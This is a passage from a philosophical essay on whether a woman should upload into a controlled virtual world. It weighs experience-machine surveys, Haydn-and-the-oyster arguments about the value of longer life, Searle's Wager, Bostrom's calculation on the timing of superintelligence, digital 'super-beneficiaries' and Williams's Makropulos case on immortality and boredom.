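Premises 3 and 4 are about what people would do and why, so researchers can test them. The evidence supports premise 3 fairly well. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Dan Weijers (2013) gave questionnaires to first-year philosophy and marketing students. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original scenario, 66 (84%) refused to plug in. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shorter version in *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study*, and 71% refused.

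Premise 4 is harder to defend. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine ignored the rules of the thought experiment in their reasons, for example by worrying that the machine wouldn't provide the promised experiences. Others mentioned responsibilities to other people, which may be a good reason to stay out but doesn't show that they thought life inside would be worse for them.

Felipe De Brigard tested a different explanation in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He suspected status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, so he reversed the choice. He asked 72 American undergraduates with no background in philosophy to imagine learning that scientists had plugged them into an experience machine by mistake, and that their whole life so far had been a computer program. They could return to reality, or stay and forget what they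 had learned. De Brigard told one group nothing about their real life, another that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and a third that they were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% of the first group chose reality, compared with 13% of the prisoners and 50% of the millionaires. In a follow-up, De Brigard added that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, and 59% chose to stay in the machine.

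If people refused Nozick's machine only because they valued reality, a large majority should have chosen to leave De Brigard's. But the study had only 24 people in each group, so the 54% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. De Brigard also didn't ask his students Nozick's original question, so the comparison depends on other researchers' samples. Writers sometimes quote the 13% as the result for the reversed machine in general, but it comes only from the group told they would wake up in prison.

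Basil Smith objected to the study in 2011 because leaving the machine means losing everyone you know. A person who stays for that reason might be loyal rather than biased. Smith also surveyed a broader group of people from two countries. When the scenario stressed having to start again, 71% chose to stay, a result similar to that of De Brigard's follow-up.

Weijers tried to remove the status quo altogether. He described a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Boris must now choose one or the other for good and will forget having chosen. About 55% of roughly eighty students said the machine would be best for him, compared with 16% who would enter Nozick's machine themselves. In *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of workshop slides, Weijers (2018) uses intermediate scenarios to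 break down this difference of about 40 points. Clearing up distractions in Nozick's wording accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and splitting Boris's past between the two lives for 12. Status quo bias in the narrow sense therefore explains less than a third of the shift, though people may also be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own.

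The slides also report two newer surveys of Americans recruited online. Weijers asked 140 people to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine that works perfectly, and to consider only their own good. Of these, 42% thought they should accept. He asked another 101 people to imagine that all their family and friends had already gone into separate machines. They would never meet these people again, inside or outside the machine, but it would supply enhanced imitations of them. In this group, 68% thought they should accept. The slides have not been peer reviewed, unlike Weijers's earlier study, but the 26-point difference is a good reason to think that much of what people value about reality is being with their family and friends.

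Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that Boris, in Weijers's story, gets far more pleasure in the machine, so someone could think that reality matters and still recommend the machine because pleasure matters more. Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy and gave it to 81 people online. Of these, 73 chose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

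Rowland's participants had no option to say that the two lives were equally good, but they did explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A bigger problem is that the result, though good evidence that people value reality, is weak evidence of how much they value it. Suppose a life is worth p + r, where p is the value of its pleasure and r the value of its contact with reality. When p is the same in both lives, people will choose reality if r is even slightly above zero, or if they suspect that it might be. In Nozick's case, they should choose reality only if r is greater than the value of the pleasure they give up.

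Other variations change how the pleasure affects the rest of life. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel much better but leaves their perception of the world alone. While 29% would enter the machine, 53% would take this pill, and 89% would take one that improved their general functioning. In 2021, Kelly Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that supplies a constant, heroin-like high but no virtual world. Only 5.3% thought it a good future to aim for.

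### What status quo bias undermines

Status quo bias weakens the inference that the 84% who refuse think reality is worth more than all that pleasure, but it doesn't show that reality is worth nothing. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still appeals to status quo bias, adds risk aversion, and points to people who find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life. But his own results are also hard for hedonism to explain. Half of his participants turned down the life of a millionaire artist in Monaco, which someone interested only in pleasure would presumably have found attractive. They seem to have cared about the particular life they had, which neither pleasure nor reality explains very well.

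The woman of forty can apply the same reversal to her own choice. Suppose she has lived happily as an upload for as long as she can remember, and somebody offers her a body, a family she has never met and forty years before she dies. If she would refuse that as firmly as she now refuses the upload, some of her reluctance probably comes from attachment to what she already has. That attachment can be rational, because she loves her children and a different family wouldn't replace them. Caution also makes sense because she can't undo the scan, while refusing today may leave her free to accept next year.

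Even if Nozick's argument succeeds completely, it doesn't show that a person offered the machine should refuse it. He asks only whether life in the machine would be the very best life, so someone who rejects hedonism can still accept the offer. A hedonistic utilitarian, meanwhile, might have to stay out, because she could persuade several other people to enter if she remained outside.

### What philosophers say

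A large majority of academic philosophers side with Nozick. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports an online survey from autumn 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, most of them in English-speaking countries, 1,785 (23%) completed it. The percentages below include people who only leaned towards an answer.

| Question | Yes, or survival | No, or death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
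| Would you enter the experience machine? | 13.3% | 76.9% | 9.7% |
| Would you choose immortality? | 44.9% | 41.3% | 13.6% |
| Is replacing the brain with a digital emulation survival or death? | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Is teletransportation using new matter survival or death? | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |

The questions on immortality and uploading went to a random sixth of the participants and to anyone else who volunteered for extra questions, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented in those answers. There is no trend to report, because the 2009 survey didn't ask about the experience machine, immortality or uploading, and the project's website, *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, lists no edition after 2020.

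A philosopher who refuses the machine might still accept the woman's offer, or refuse it for an unrelated reason. More than half of those who answered think that uploading kills you, which would be reason enough to refuse, whatever they think about happiness. The 76.9% figure also shouldn't be given much extra weight just because it comes from philosophers. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested whether philosophers resist the biases that affect other people. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers misread or embellished the scenario, compared with 39% of the laypeople, and philosophers' answers to different versions were only slightly more consistent.

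### A virtual world with other people in it

An uploaded life needn't resemble life in the tank. Suppose the woman's new world contains thousands of other uploads who make their own decisions, and nobody has scripted what happens. She also remembers signing the agreement, so she knows where she is. In all the surveys above that used a machine with a virtual world, the user believes that world is ordinary reality, so the results are a poor guide to what people would think of her world.

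Nozick's point about doing things has little force against such a world. If she writes a novel there, she has really written one, because she chose the sentences and other people can read them. She can also teach, prove a theorem or talk a friend out of a bad marriage. Climbing a virtual mountain can be a difficult thing to do, as winning at chess is, even though it isn't climbing a real mountain. She loses the ability to do things that require the physical world, such as nursing her father, unless the organisation gives her some way to act outside.

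She can also be a certain sort of person, since she has real choices to make and real people to treat well or badly. But virtues that depend on danger are harder to develop. If the worst that can happen to her is some pain and a trip to the hospital, as in Equestria, she will have few chances to be very brave.

There is a little evidence on whether real choices affect people's verdicts. In a 2011 version of the Boris study, Weijers told students that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 75 of 124 (60%) recommended it. In the later version he said it only felt as though they did, and support was about 55%. That drop is small enough to be due to chance.

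In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers argues that the objects in virtual worlds are real. A virtual tree is a digital object, a pattern of bits in a computer, rather than a hallucinated physical tree, and it can affect other digital objects and the people who encounter it. Chalmers grants that a virtual kitten isn't a real kitten, but he holds that a friendship in a virtual world is a real friendship. He also thinks that virtual worlds can in principle support lives as meaningful as ordinary ones. Nozick's machine differs from them, in his view, because everything in it is programmed in advance.

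If Chalmers is right, the woman isn't living in an illusion. But Nozick's third reason was that a man-made world is no deeper than what people can construct, and a digital tree can exist and still be shallow in that way. A botanist can study a wild tree for a lifetime and find things that nobody put there. In the virtual forest, she may find only what the designers included and consequences of their rules that they didn't notice. So Nozick's reason still holds, though it matters more to a botanist or a mystic than to someone who cares mainly about friends and mathematics.

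Nozick considered a shared machine in 1989 and found it less objectionable but "objectionable nevertheless", because people want their world to be actual as well as shared. But his version gives everyone a coordinated piece of the same illusion, and he thought people inside a machine would make no free choices. The woman and her neighbours do make choices, and their effect on one another is as actual as anything in a physical town.

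### When the controller arranges every success

Now suppose the controller secretly prevents anything she attempts from failing. When she writes her novel, the controller steers it towards readers who would have loved anything, so she is always famous.

One way to measure what she has lost is by how much her effort improves her chance of success. In an ordinary world, a good novel might have a 30% chance of finding admirers and a bad one a 5% chance, so writing well adds 25 percentage points. If the controller guarantees admirers, both chances are 100% and writing well adds nothing. The loss comes from the guarantee rather than from help itself. If the controller only doubled both chances, to 60% and 10%, writing well would add 50 points, twice as much as before.

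Nozick's first reason therefore applies again to achievements. She still writes the book, but the controller produces the success, much as the result machine would. His second reason applies again only in part. She believes that she could fail, so she can show real courage or patience, just as a soldier is brave to charge at guns he believes are loaded, even if they aren't. But she is wrong about her talents, and after centuries without a failure she may have become vain without choosing to.

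The woman's contact with reality suffers most, and Chalmers's argument that virtual objects are real doesn't restore it. Her virtual trophy may be a real digital object, but she is wrong about what it signifies, as she would be if it were metal. In the film *The Truman Show*, the hero lives among solid houses and living actors, but he is badly wrong about his life because a television producer has arranged it all. The woman could have more contact with reality in a virtual world where nobody deceived her than Truman has in his physical one.

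A controller that has promised her happiness has a motive to cheat like this, because failure makes people miserable. She couldn't detect the cheating from inside, since a rigged life and a lucky one would feel the same. Telling her would end the deception but might also spoil her enjoyment, as it does for a child who learns that her father has been losing at chess on purpose. The controller could instead let her fail sometimes, which would answer Nozick's complaint about achievement but might make her less happy than she could be.

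## Haydn and the oyster: how much length is worth

A year in a world where someone else arranges every success may be worth less than an ordinary year. But the woman would get far more of these years, and enough of them might make up the difference.

The philosopher Roger Crisp devised a thought experiment about the value of a longer life for *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), and BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster* reprints it. You are a soul in heaven, and an angel offers you a choice of two lives on Earth. You can be the composer Joseph Haydn, who writes wonderful music, is successful and popular in his own lifetime, and enjoys travel and field sports. Or you can be an oyster and feel only mild pleasure, like a very drunk person in a warm bath. You ask for Haydn's life, which will end at seventy-seven. To change your mind, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

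Suppose that a year as Haydn is worth 100 units of well-being and a year as the oyster is worth 0.01. Haydn's 77 years then total 7,700 units. The oyster's life reaches the same total after 770,000 years and exceeds it from then on.

The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart had already used an oyster to make this point in *The Nature of Existence*. Richard Kraut (2017) describes the argument in *Oysters and Experience Machines*. McTaggart compared a million years of human life, full of knowledge, virtue and love, with an oyster-like life that has very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. He thought that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and eventually a million times better. With the figures above, the oyster would need to live for ten billion years to match a Haydn who lived for a million years.

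Some people may side with Haydn only because they can't imagine being an oyster. Parfit (2004), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, offers a human version. He could have another hundred years of extremely high quality, which he calls the Century of Ecstasy, or he could live for ever in the Drab Eternity, where nothing is bad but the only good things are muzak and potatoes. Parfit prefers the Century and expects many people to agree. If good days add up, he and those who agree with him are mistaken, because the Century has a finite value and the value of the drab days grows without limit. Imagining that the potatoes would become boring changes the example, in which every day of the Drab Eternity is worth living.

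### Reasons not to add up the years

Kraut considers the possibility that an oyster's pleasures never add up to a larger good. An oyster may want food now, but it has no idea of itself as something that will exist tomorrow, so perhaps it only has one small good after another. But the same reasoning applies to pain, and it would mean that a year of suffering is no worse for a simple animal than a day of it, which is hard to believe. The argument also wouldn't help the woman decide, because as an upload she would remember last year and make plans for the next.

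John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that some pleasures are better in kind than others. He counted one pleasure as higher than another if people who know both prefer it even when it brings more discontent, and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other that they are capable of enjoying. Haydn's pleasures would probably pass this test. But these people can enjoy anything for only eighty years or so, so their preferences are weak evidence about 770,000 years. Mill also faces a problem as a hedonist. Henry Sidgwick, whom Parfit quotes, argued that any comparison of the quality of pleasures must really be a comparison of quantity. If Haydn's pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, the 100 units already include this, and the oyster's total still catches up. If they are better for some other reason, then something besides pleasure matters.

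Parfit replies that Sidgwick would be right if all pleasures lay on the same scale, and denies that they do. He thinks each drab day has some value, but no number of them could be as good as the Century of Ecstasy. Philosophers call this lexical superiority. Parfit and Kraut defend a version in which enough of the greater good outweighs any amount of the lesser one. In a stronger version, even the smallest amount of the greater good does. Cardinal Newman took the stronger view of evils, and thought that no amount of pain could be as bad as the least sin. If Haydn's pleasures were superior in the stronger sense, a person ought to give up a lifetime of comfortable evenings for one minute of composing.

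Kraut thinks the weaker version needs no further explanation. He knows what a mildly pleasant taste and the best human experiences are like, and he finds it self-evident that no amount of the first could match a good human life. But he has never experienced a mildly pleasant taste lasting thousands of years, and people are bad at imagining such long periods. John Broome, in *Weighing Lives* (2004), sees no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about very large numbers. Kraut also compares the oyster to a student who writes only C papers and, however many she writes, is a worse student than one who writes a few A papers. This comparison seems misleading, because grades measure how good a student is, not how much good work she has produced. Ranking lives in the same way would mean ranking them by their average year, which would imply that Haydn's life would have been better if he had died straight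 after his best year.

A less drastic idea is that each added year is worth slightly less than the one before. If the value falls by 0.1% a year, the oyster's total approaches 10 units but never exceeds it, while Haydn's 77 years are still worth about 7,415. The total stays limited only if the value falls fast enough. If the oyster's second year were worth half as much as its first, its third year a third as much, and so on, its total would grow without limit and overtake Haydn's, though the number of years needed has more than 334,000 digits.

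It is hard to explain why later years should be worth less when the oyster enjoys its millionth year exactly as much as its first. The rule that keeps the oyster's life from outweighing Haydn's would also apply to an upload. After 5,000 happy years, her next year would be worth less than 1% of her first, however much she was looking forward to it, so a controller who deleted her then would do her very little harm.

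Other philosophers judge a life partly by its shape. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), David Velleman argues that a life that starts badly and improves can be better than one that starts well and declines, even if the good moments in each add up to the same amount. Haydn's life has this kind of development, and the oyster's has none. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (2001), Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi found evidence that shape affects people's judgements. Their participants rated a wonderful life that ended suddenly as more desirable than the same life with some extra, mildly pleasant years at the end. But they were rating a fictional woman's life, not turning down years of their own. Taken literally, their ratings mean that someone who has had a wonderful life should be sorry to hear that she has a few mildly pleasant years left. Even if shape matters, we still need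 to know how many extra years a good shape is worth. Unless it is worth more than any number of them, a long enough oyster life would still be better than Haydn's.

### From Haydn to the oyster in small steps

Few people would exchange Haydn's life for the oyster's in one go, but a series of small trades seems to lead there. Haydn's 77 years might be worth 100 units each. An angel offers to double the length of his life if each year is 10% less good, which gives 154 years at 90 units. That sounds like an excellent bargain. The angel then offers the same terms again, for 308 years at 81 units, and keeps repeating the offer.

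1. Doubling the length of a good life while making each year 10% less good makes the life better.
2. If a second life is better than a first, and a third is better than the second, then the third is better than the first.
3. After 88 of these trades, each year is worth slightly less than 0.01 units, and the life lasts about 24 billion billion billion years.

It follows that an oyster-like life, if it is long enough, is better than Haydn's.

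A believer in lexical superiority has to reject the first premise at some point in the series, and hold that some life is so good that no increase in length could make up for a loss of 10%. Parfit recognizes that this is difficult. Mozart and muzak seem to belong to different categories, but Haydn is only a little below Mozart, other composers are only a little below Haydn, and so on. It is hard to believe that the best music is worth more than any amount of music that is nearly as good. Parfit discusses a similar series of steps between whole populations, and thinks one would have to stop near the top, by refusing to lose Mozart. Near the bottom, the choice might be between a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro* and an even worse one, and nobody could claim that it matters infinitely which survives. He admits that his view sometimes seems crazy to him.

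Diminishing value makes it easier to say where to stop. If each year is worth 0.1% less than the one before, the first five trades improve the life, which then lasts 2,464 years. The sixth makes it slightly worse, because another 2,464 years would add too little value to make up for a 10% loss in every year. There is also no point at which extra years suddenly can't make up for a tiny loss of quality. Someone who takes this view has to turn down another 2,464 very good years, but that seems easier to accept than preferring the oyster's life.

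In *Rethinking the Good* (2012), Larry Temkin takes seriously the possibility that the second premise is false. Each life could then be better than the last, and Haydn's could still be better than the oyster's. But a person with these preferences would pay a little for each of the 88 trades, since each is an improvement, and then pay again to swap the final life for Haydn's. She would end up with the life she started with and less money.

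The woman's uploaded life wouldn't be an oyster's, since she would have friends and interesting work. Kraut thinks that well-being consists entirely of experiences, of which pleasure is only one kind, so on his view an upload could have all the higher goods. To refuse on grounds of lexical superiority, the woman has to name a higher good that the uploaded life lacks, and autonomy is the obvious candidate. She might hold that forty years of running her own life are better than any number of happy years under a controller. Small trades are a problem for this position too, since she would probably let the organisation choose her doctor in return for ten more happy years, and after that her diet or her home town. But losing the power to leave is a different kind of loss, because she either has that power or doesn't, so the trade that takes it away is a natural one to refuse.

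### When the upload might not survive

So far the angel has guaranteed both lives, but the woman can't be sure she would survive the scan. Suppose her forty mortal years are worth 10 units each, and her 1,000 uploaded years would be worth only 5 each because of the controller. Refusing gives her 400 units. Uploading gives her 5,000 if she survives and nothing if she doesn't, so its expected value is 5,000 times her chance of survival, which is more than 400 whenever that chance is above 8%.

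This is a low threshold. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 27.5% of philosophers count emulation as survival. If she took that figure as her own chance of survival, the expected value of uploading would be 1,375 units, more than three times the value of refusing. But the calculation depends heavily on the value of late years. If each year is worth 1% less than the one before, her mortal life is worth 331 units and her uploaded life 500, so she needs a 66% chance of survival.

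In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) argues that even a fairly small chance of death makes uploading irrational. He calls his argument Searle's Wager, after the philosopher John Searle, who denies that computers can think. Searle imagines himself in a room where he answers questions in Chinese by looking up the symbols in a rule book. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand a word, and he thinks computers don't understand anything either. If he is right, a person who uploads dies, and an unconscious machine takes her place. If the futurist Ray Kurzweil is right, she survives, free of disease and far more intelligent. Someone who refuses to upload stays alive either way and can still have enhancements that leave the brain intact.

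Agar accepts that his readers may be 80% confident that Kurzweil is right and Searle is wrong, but he thinks they should take the other 20% seriously because intelligent people disagree about the question. Waiting to observe the first uploads wouldn't settle it, because an unconscious upload would insist that it was conscious just as a conscious one would.

The wager's name recalls Pascal's argument for believing in God, but Agar's rewards are finite, unlike the infinite one Pascal promised, so their size matters. With an 80% chance of survival, refusing is the better bet for the woman only if a successful upload would give her less than 25% more than she would have had anyway. In her case, 5,000 units is twelve and a half times as much as 400.

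Agar gives three reasons for thinking that the gain would be small. He thinks medicine is likely to stop ageing before anyone can upload, so people who refuse might live for a thousand years in their own bodies. He also thinks that huge benefits are worth less to us than their size suggests. Most people would rather have one chance in ten of winning $1 million than one in a thousand of winning $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average. Finally, a vastly more intelligent person might stop caring about her own children. The first reason is the most important, but it doesn't apply to the woman, who can expect forty more years, not a thousand. Agar makes an exception for the terminally ill.

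Neil Levy, in *Searle's wager*, replies that a rule against doing anything that might kill you would give no guidance, because too many actions might, including driving to the shops. This is a good objection to Agar's more sweeping statements, such as his claim that uploading is irrational for anyone who isn't certain that Kurzweil is right. It is less effective against the rest of his article, where he accepts that a tiny chance of death might not be enough to make uploading irrational, and that the quality of Searle's argument therefore matters. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), Levy also disputed Agar's claim that uploading would bring only minimal benefits. That seems the better objection, because the risk worth taking depends on the benefit. A 20% risk of death is far too high for a trip to the shops, but many patients would accept it for an operation that could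 give them decades.

The woman's freedom to accept later is a better reason than Agar's for refusing today. If she waits until she is about to die, she can have her forty mortal years and the uploaded ones as well. But an accident could kill her first, or dementia could damage her brain before the scan. Waiting is better if the 400 units she keeps outweigh the risk of missing the uploaded life. They do whenever the chance of missing the scan, multiplied by the chance of surviving it, is below 8%. If she thinks she has a 20% chance of missing it, she should wait unless she is more than 40% confident that people survive uploading. This assumes that the organisation would still take her at eighty.

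### Forty years or 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom makes the same kind of calculation for everyone now alive. He asks how much risk of killing everybody would be worth taking to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, if it could cure ageing. He compares this to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The average person has about forty years left. If everybody's yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, roughly 0.07%, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Building superintelligence would therefore raise life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 97%. If it added only twenty years, the limit would be 33%. Bostrom mentions uploading, with backup copies, only as a way to live far longer still.

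The 97% figure comes from Bostrom's first model, which treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as forty. He doesn't recommend taking such a risk, and he later questions the model. He points out that few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining life or die at once, so he uses a curve from health economics on which additional years gradually lose value. On the standard form of that curve, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as forty. This would raise the woman's break-even chance of survival from 8% to about 15%, which is still low.

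Bostrom also tries discounting, giving a benefit less weight simply because it comes later. His medium rate is 3% a year, and at that rate the woman should refuse even if she were certain to survive. Her forty mortal years would be worth about 235 units, and her thousand uploaded years, at half the quality, about 167. But this rate also implies that at forty she should care only half as much about a year of her life at sixty-three as about the current year, and she is unlikely to agree with that once she is sixty-three.

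The choice is even simpler on a "full cup" view, which holds that it is bad to die before about seventy but that living much longer adds little. The woman would have only thirty years left that counted, so her mortal life would be worth 300 units and her uploaded life 150. Bostrom thinks the view is attractive mainly because old age now tends to bring illness, loneliness and a loss of independence, and he sees no reason why years of youthful health should stop being valuable at seventy. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. This is good evidence that life can be worth continuing at eighty, even in poor health, but it isn't evidence about life at eight hundred.

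The woman would gamble only with her own life, while whoever launches a superintelligence gambles with everyone's, including the lives of people who would rather keep their forty years. Bostrom also counts only the interests of people who already exist. In an earlier 2003 paper, he also counted future generations and showed that very long delays to new technology could then be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

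### Happier minds than hers

If future minds count too, the woman has a new problem. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), argue that digital minds could get far more well-being out of a given amount of resources than humans can. They could live for a very long time, and they might run much faster than a brain, fitting many years of experience into one. They could be cheap to run and easy to copy, and their designers might give them pleasures more intense than any evolution gave us. Shulman and Bostrom call such minds "super-beneficiaries".

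Some of this is speculative. Agar, for instance, wonders whether a mind that ran too fast could be conscious, since the quickest things our brains do, such as working out where a tennis ball is going, happen without our awareness. But if even part of this is right, uploading looks better than in the calculations above, because the organisation might be able to make the woman's years much better than her mortal ones.

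Running somebody else in her place would probably produce even more happiness. She would arrive with a mind that evolved for life in a body, along with her old worries and a limited capacity for joy. Suppose the electricity that runs her at 5 units of happiness a year could instead run ten specially designed minds at 50 units each. Keeping her would then mean 495 fewer units a year, so total utilitarianism would favour deleting her and running the other ten.

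The replacements don't have to be ecstatic either. Parfit showed that the total view leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. If designers could run barely conscious, mildly contented minds like the oyster's with little enough computing power, the best use of the woman's computer, on this view, might be to fill it with them.

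This resembles a case Nozick used against utilitarianism. His utility monster gains more happiness from any resource than other people lose by giving it up, so utilitarians seem obliged to give it everything. Parfit dismissed the example because the monster's life would have to be millions of times as good as ours, and nobody can imagine such a life. Shulman and Bostrom make the case harder to dismiss by describing ways somebody might build such a creature.

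The woman could reply that morality is about benefiting people who exist, and that a mind nobody has created doesn't miss anything. This would protect her only until the organisation created some super-beneficiaries, who would then exist too and would gain more from her electricity than she would. She would be better protected by a right to go on living that the organisation may not override for the sake of a larger total of well-being, but a strict utilitarian doesn't recognise such rights. So she should be nervous if a strict utilitarian runs the organisation. It might value its reputation for keeping promises, but it would keep its promise to her only as long as this produced more well-being than breaking it.

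Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of the world's resources and humans get the rest. A total utilitarian would then have nearly everything she wanted. Humans might do very well too, because 0.01% of an enormously rich economy could be more than they have now. This is a sensible bargain for anyone unsure which moral theory is right, though a total utilitarian with no doubts would still want the last 0.01%.

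## The Makropulos case: whether an endless life can stay good

The calculations in favour of uploading mostly assume that the woman's late years would still be worth something, even if less than her early ones. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that anyone who lived long enough would run out of reasons to continue. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), he argues that it is a good thing we are mortal, because a life without death would be meaningless.

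Williams took his title from a play by Karel Čapek, which Janáček turned into an opera. The father of its heroine, Elina Makropulos, was physician to a sixteenth-century emperor and tested an elixir of life on her. As Williams tells it, she is now 342 and has been 42 for three centuries, though in the play she seems to be 337 and 37. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, wonder whether Williams chose 42 because that was his age when he gave the lecture. She has become bored and cold, and says that singing and silence are the same in the end. The elixir lasts three hundred years, so she needs another dose, but she refuses it and dies. A young woman destroys the formula while some older men protest.

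### Reasons to go on living

Williams thinks that Elina has lost her categorical desires, which give people a reason to stay alive. Most everyday desires are conditional on being alive. A patient who hopes to die tonight can still want painkillers this afternoon. Someone with a categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a novel or see her children grow up, has a reason to be alive next year. In Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* (2016), a 42-year-old doctor says he would upload himself because his research should produce results over the next several centuries.

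Williams sets two conditions an endless life must meet before I have reason to want it. It must clearly be me who lives on, and the life must suit the aims I have now in wanting to survive. Under the second condition, a woman who wants to live for her children's sake gains little from a future in which she has forgotten them and cares only about chess.

Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, reconstruct his argument in steps, which come to roughly this:

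1. Given enough time, a person will satisfy or lose interest in every categorical desire she now has.
2. After that, she will either be intolerably bored or have acquired different categorical desires.
3. If she is bored, she has no reason to go on.
4. If her desires are entirely different, the life no longer suits the aims she has now, and it may not even be hers.

So she has no reason now to want to live beyond that point, because she will eventually run out of interests unless her character changes, and if it changes, it will no longer be the character whose survival she cared about.

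The fourth step is less obvious, and a case from Jeff McMahan helps to explain it. In it, you are twenty and have an illness that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more happy years but transform your personality. You would drop your closest friends for people you now find annoying, and spend your life on projects that now seem bizarre to you. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. Anyone who hesitates or refuses seems to care about more than how long and happy their future is.

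### Whether interests can last

John Martin Fischer attacked the first step in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). Some pleasures exhaust themselves, so a climber may want to reach the top of Everest only once. Others, among which Fischer counts food, music, sex and prayer, are repeatable if sensibly spaced. The philosopher Corliss Lamont made the point with water, which he still loved after drinking it for sixty-two years. This is a poor example, because wanting water is a typical conditional desire and doesn't give anyone a reason to live. Fischer offers a better one, a comfortable life with good meals and beautiful music every week and great sex once a month, for ever. It lacks much of what people value, but it is hard to believe that the person living it would have no reason to prefer it to death.

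How well spacing out a pleasure prevents boredom depends on what causes the boredom. Someone who plays a favourite song weekly for twenty years hears it 1,040 times, and an upload who played it once a year would take more than a thousand years to hear it as often. If people tire of a song because they have heard it too often lately, the upload could enjoy it indefinitely. But if people tire of it after a fixed number of hearings, however far apart, spacing only delays the boredom, because in an endless life even one hearing every million years would eventually reach that number.

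Shelly Kagan thinks something like this would happen. After millions of paintings, he says, there would be new ones to see, but none that could engage you afresh. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin reply that he seems to imagine life as a library with a fixed number of books, which a reader mines for information and then leaves behind. But new books keep appearing, they say, and people don't value friendship for the information in it. It would be bizarre to say you had made many friends and got what there was to get out of them. They also think Williams pays too little attention to desires about other people and the world. Someone who wants to cure diseases will not soon run out of diseases to work on, since new viruses keep emerging.

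I find the reply convincing for the first few thousand years. The doctor in Scientific American also wants to see what the world is like in 10,000 years, and no amount of living before then could satisfy that desire. But the woman would depend on the organisation for projects like these. She can't work on malaria if the organisation doesn't let her affect anything outside, and she can't see the world in 10,000 years if they won't show it to her. A controller that solved every problem in her world to keep her happy would also remove some of her best reasons to go on.

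Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009), in *Immortality without boredom*, object that Williams conflates two conditions that psychologists distinguish. Situational boredom is a response to something in particular, such as a long meeting or an overplayed song. Habitual boredom, which is what Elina suffers from, is a lasting lack of interest in things generally. Repetition causes the first kind, but it doesn't follow that enough repetition produces the second. They conclude that Williams has given no persuasive argument that an immortal with unchanging categorical desires must be bored. Their objection moves the burden of proof back to Williams, but it can't show that an immortal wouldn't become bored, because psychologists have only studied people who live for a century at most. Mikel Burley's *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) proposes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims, which seems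 right for lives of many thousands of years.

Thaddeus Metz rejects the third step. He argues that Mother Teresa's life would have been meaningful because of the people she helped, even if every minute of her work with the poor had bored her. Perhaps Elina had a reason to live that she didn't feel. But this reply is of little help to the woman, because the organisation has promised her happiness.

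### Becoming someone else by degrees

The fourth step seems to prove too much. David Benatar points out that small children have none of the categorical desires they will have as adults, so by Williams's reasoning they have no reason to grow up. *The (un)desirability of immortality* gives the example of one of its own writers, a philosopher who as a child wanted to be a professional footballer and had no idea what a philosopher did. He surely still had reason to live to adulthood. The bioethicist James Hughes, in the Scientific American article, worries that someone who lives for 5,000 years will change so much that it becomes meaningless to say she has lived longer. He asks whether he is really the same person he was at five. Perhaps he isn't, but few children would be better off dying before they changed that much.

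A defender of Williams can say that a child doesn't yet have a settled character to lose, whereas a woman of forty does. This reply helps a little, but plenty of adults are glad to have outlived the ambitions they had at twenty.

McMahan's treatment also changes everything at once, while people normally change a little at a time. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a life to a rope, in which no thread runs the whole length but each overlaps with others. If a person replaces a fifth of her categorical desires every ten years, she keeps about 11% of the original ones after a century and about 0.1% after three centuries. But at every point she shares four-fifths of her current desires with the person she will be in ten years, so she always has a good reason to want another ten years.

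Marya Schechtman answers that people can lose their identity slowly as well as quickly. Parfit's example was a young Russian nobleman who wants to give his land to the peasants and fears that he will grow into a selfish old man. Telling him that the change will be gradual would not comfort him. So gradual change isn't always harmless, and its cause matters. A gardener who takes up botany to understand her roses has followed one of her own interests into another. Someone who takes it up because an employer slowly wore down her other interests has changed just as gradually, but has much less reason to be pleased.

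Chappell's argument also works better for a person who can choose to stop living. Elina could have decided each decade whether the next was worth living, based on her desires at the time. The woman who signs an agreement with no exit must decide for all her later selves, including ones whose desires she can't imagine.

### Whether values depend on a limited lifetime

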